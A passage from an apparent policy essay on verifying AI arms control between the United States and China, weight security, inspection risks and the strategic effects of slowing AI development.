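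The monitors would have to work quickly. If they checked records every 30 days and took two weeks to resolve a discrepancy, they could confirm an undeclared 90-day run by about day 44. That would leave time to complain, negotiate and perhaps halt the run. With the same delays, monitoring would be almost useless against a month-long run.

Inspection need not expose weights, but the risk depends on what inspectors are trying to establish.

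| Claim to verify | Evidence needed | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| There are no hidden large data centers | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Where to aim a strike |
| There was no large undeclared training run | Records from the chips | How much computation each project uses |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Supervised tests of the model | What it can do and how to make it fail |
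| Nobody has changed the model since the tests | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Very little, if inspectors can't copy the file |

None of these checks requires giving inspectors the weights. The greater danger is that letting people or equipment into a data center could create a way to reach the weights, and a site built to SL5 would try to keep both out. Daley describes chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used without revealing the training process. The owner could send that proof out over a one-way connection while the inspectors stayed outside.

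Some researchers want chips that enforce limits as well as report on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use such chips to assure each other that AI development won't greatly change the balance of power. But *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and it would not cover any older chips.

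Inspections would also reveal targets. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare partly because giving inspectors enough access to verify compliance can expose a state's weaknesses to a future enemy. A complete list of a country's data centers, for example, would help anyone planning to bomb them. Resilience makes transparency safer, because a state with many backup sites risks less by revealing where they are.

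If model weights can be stolen, a country can get around an agreement that limits training runs. China, for example, could obey every limit and still acquire the best American model. It would have no training run to declare for that model, and could run it at a site too small to attract much attention. Such an agreement therefore needs either secure weights or much more intrusive monitoring of how countries use their chips.

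The same problem affects a proposal by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They doubt that states can control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This could give a rival less reason to strike a commercial data center. But copying a commercial model onto a military network takes hours, so the distinction would last only if both sides controlled where the weights went.

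Political conditions have improved slightly. CNAS reports that President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A few weeks later, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. A channel for talks is still valuable without one, because officials could use it to explain an intrusion or a failed training run before anyone retaliated.

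### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development, as some have proposed, would reduce the incentive to strike by making a lead less valuable. In the earlier example, doubling every month made a six-month lead worth a factor of 64. If doubling took three months, the same lead would be worth a factor of four. Slower progress would also give the trailing state more time to protect its nuclear forces and both governments more time to negotiate.

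In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that the United States extend its AI lead to gain more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Its proposals for extending the lead include tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and weight-protection guidelines that the government would test in its own facility.

Security matters a great deal to the leading country if it is considering a slowdown. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and makes its companies wait three months before they use a powerful new model to build the next one. If the weights are secure and China moves no faster than America did, the United States is still five months ahead when the wait ends. If China steals the model on the first day and continues at 38 percent of the American speed, as in the earlier estimate, China is about a month ahead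 when the wait ends.

A longer American lead would give China more to fear, so the United States would have to convince China that it was using the extra time for safety. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing, which would let the United States check on Chinese projects without waiting for a treaty. China would need comparable ways to check on American projects, or it couldn't tell whether the United States was pausing or secretly speeding up.

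If both countries agreed to slow down, the penalty for cheating would also affect the risk of war. If the penalty were bombing the cheater's data centers, each side would have a new reason to go to war, perhaps over a disputed chip record. A safer penalty would be to release the other country from its own limits after a confirmed breach. That would punish the cheater by restarting the race, and either government could reverse it once the dispute was settled.
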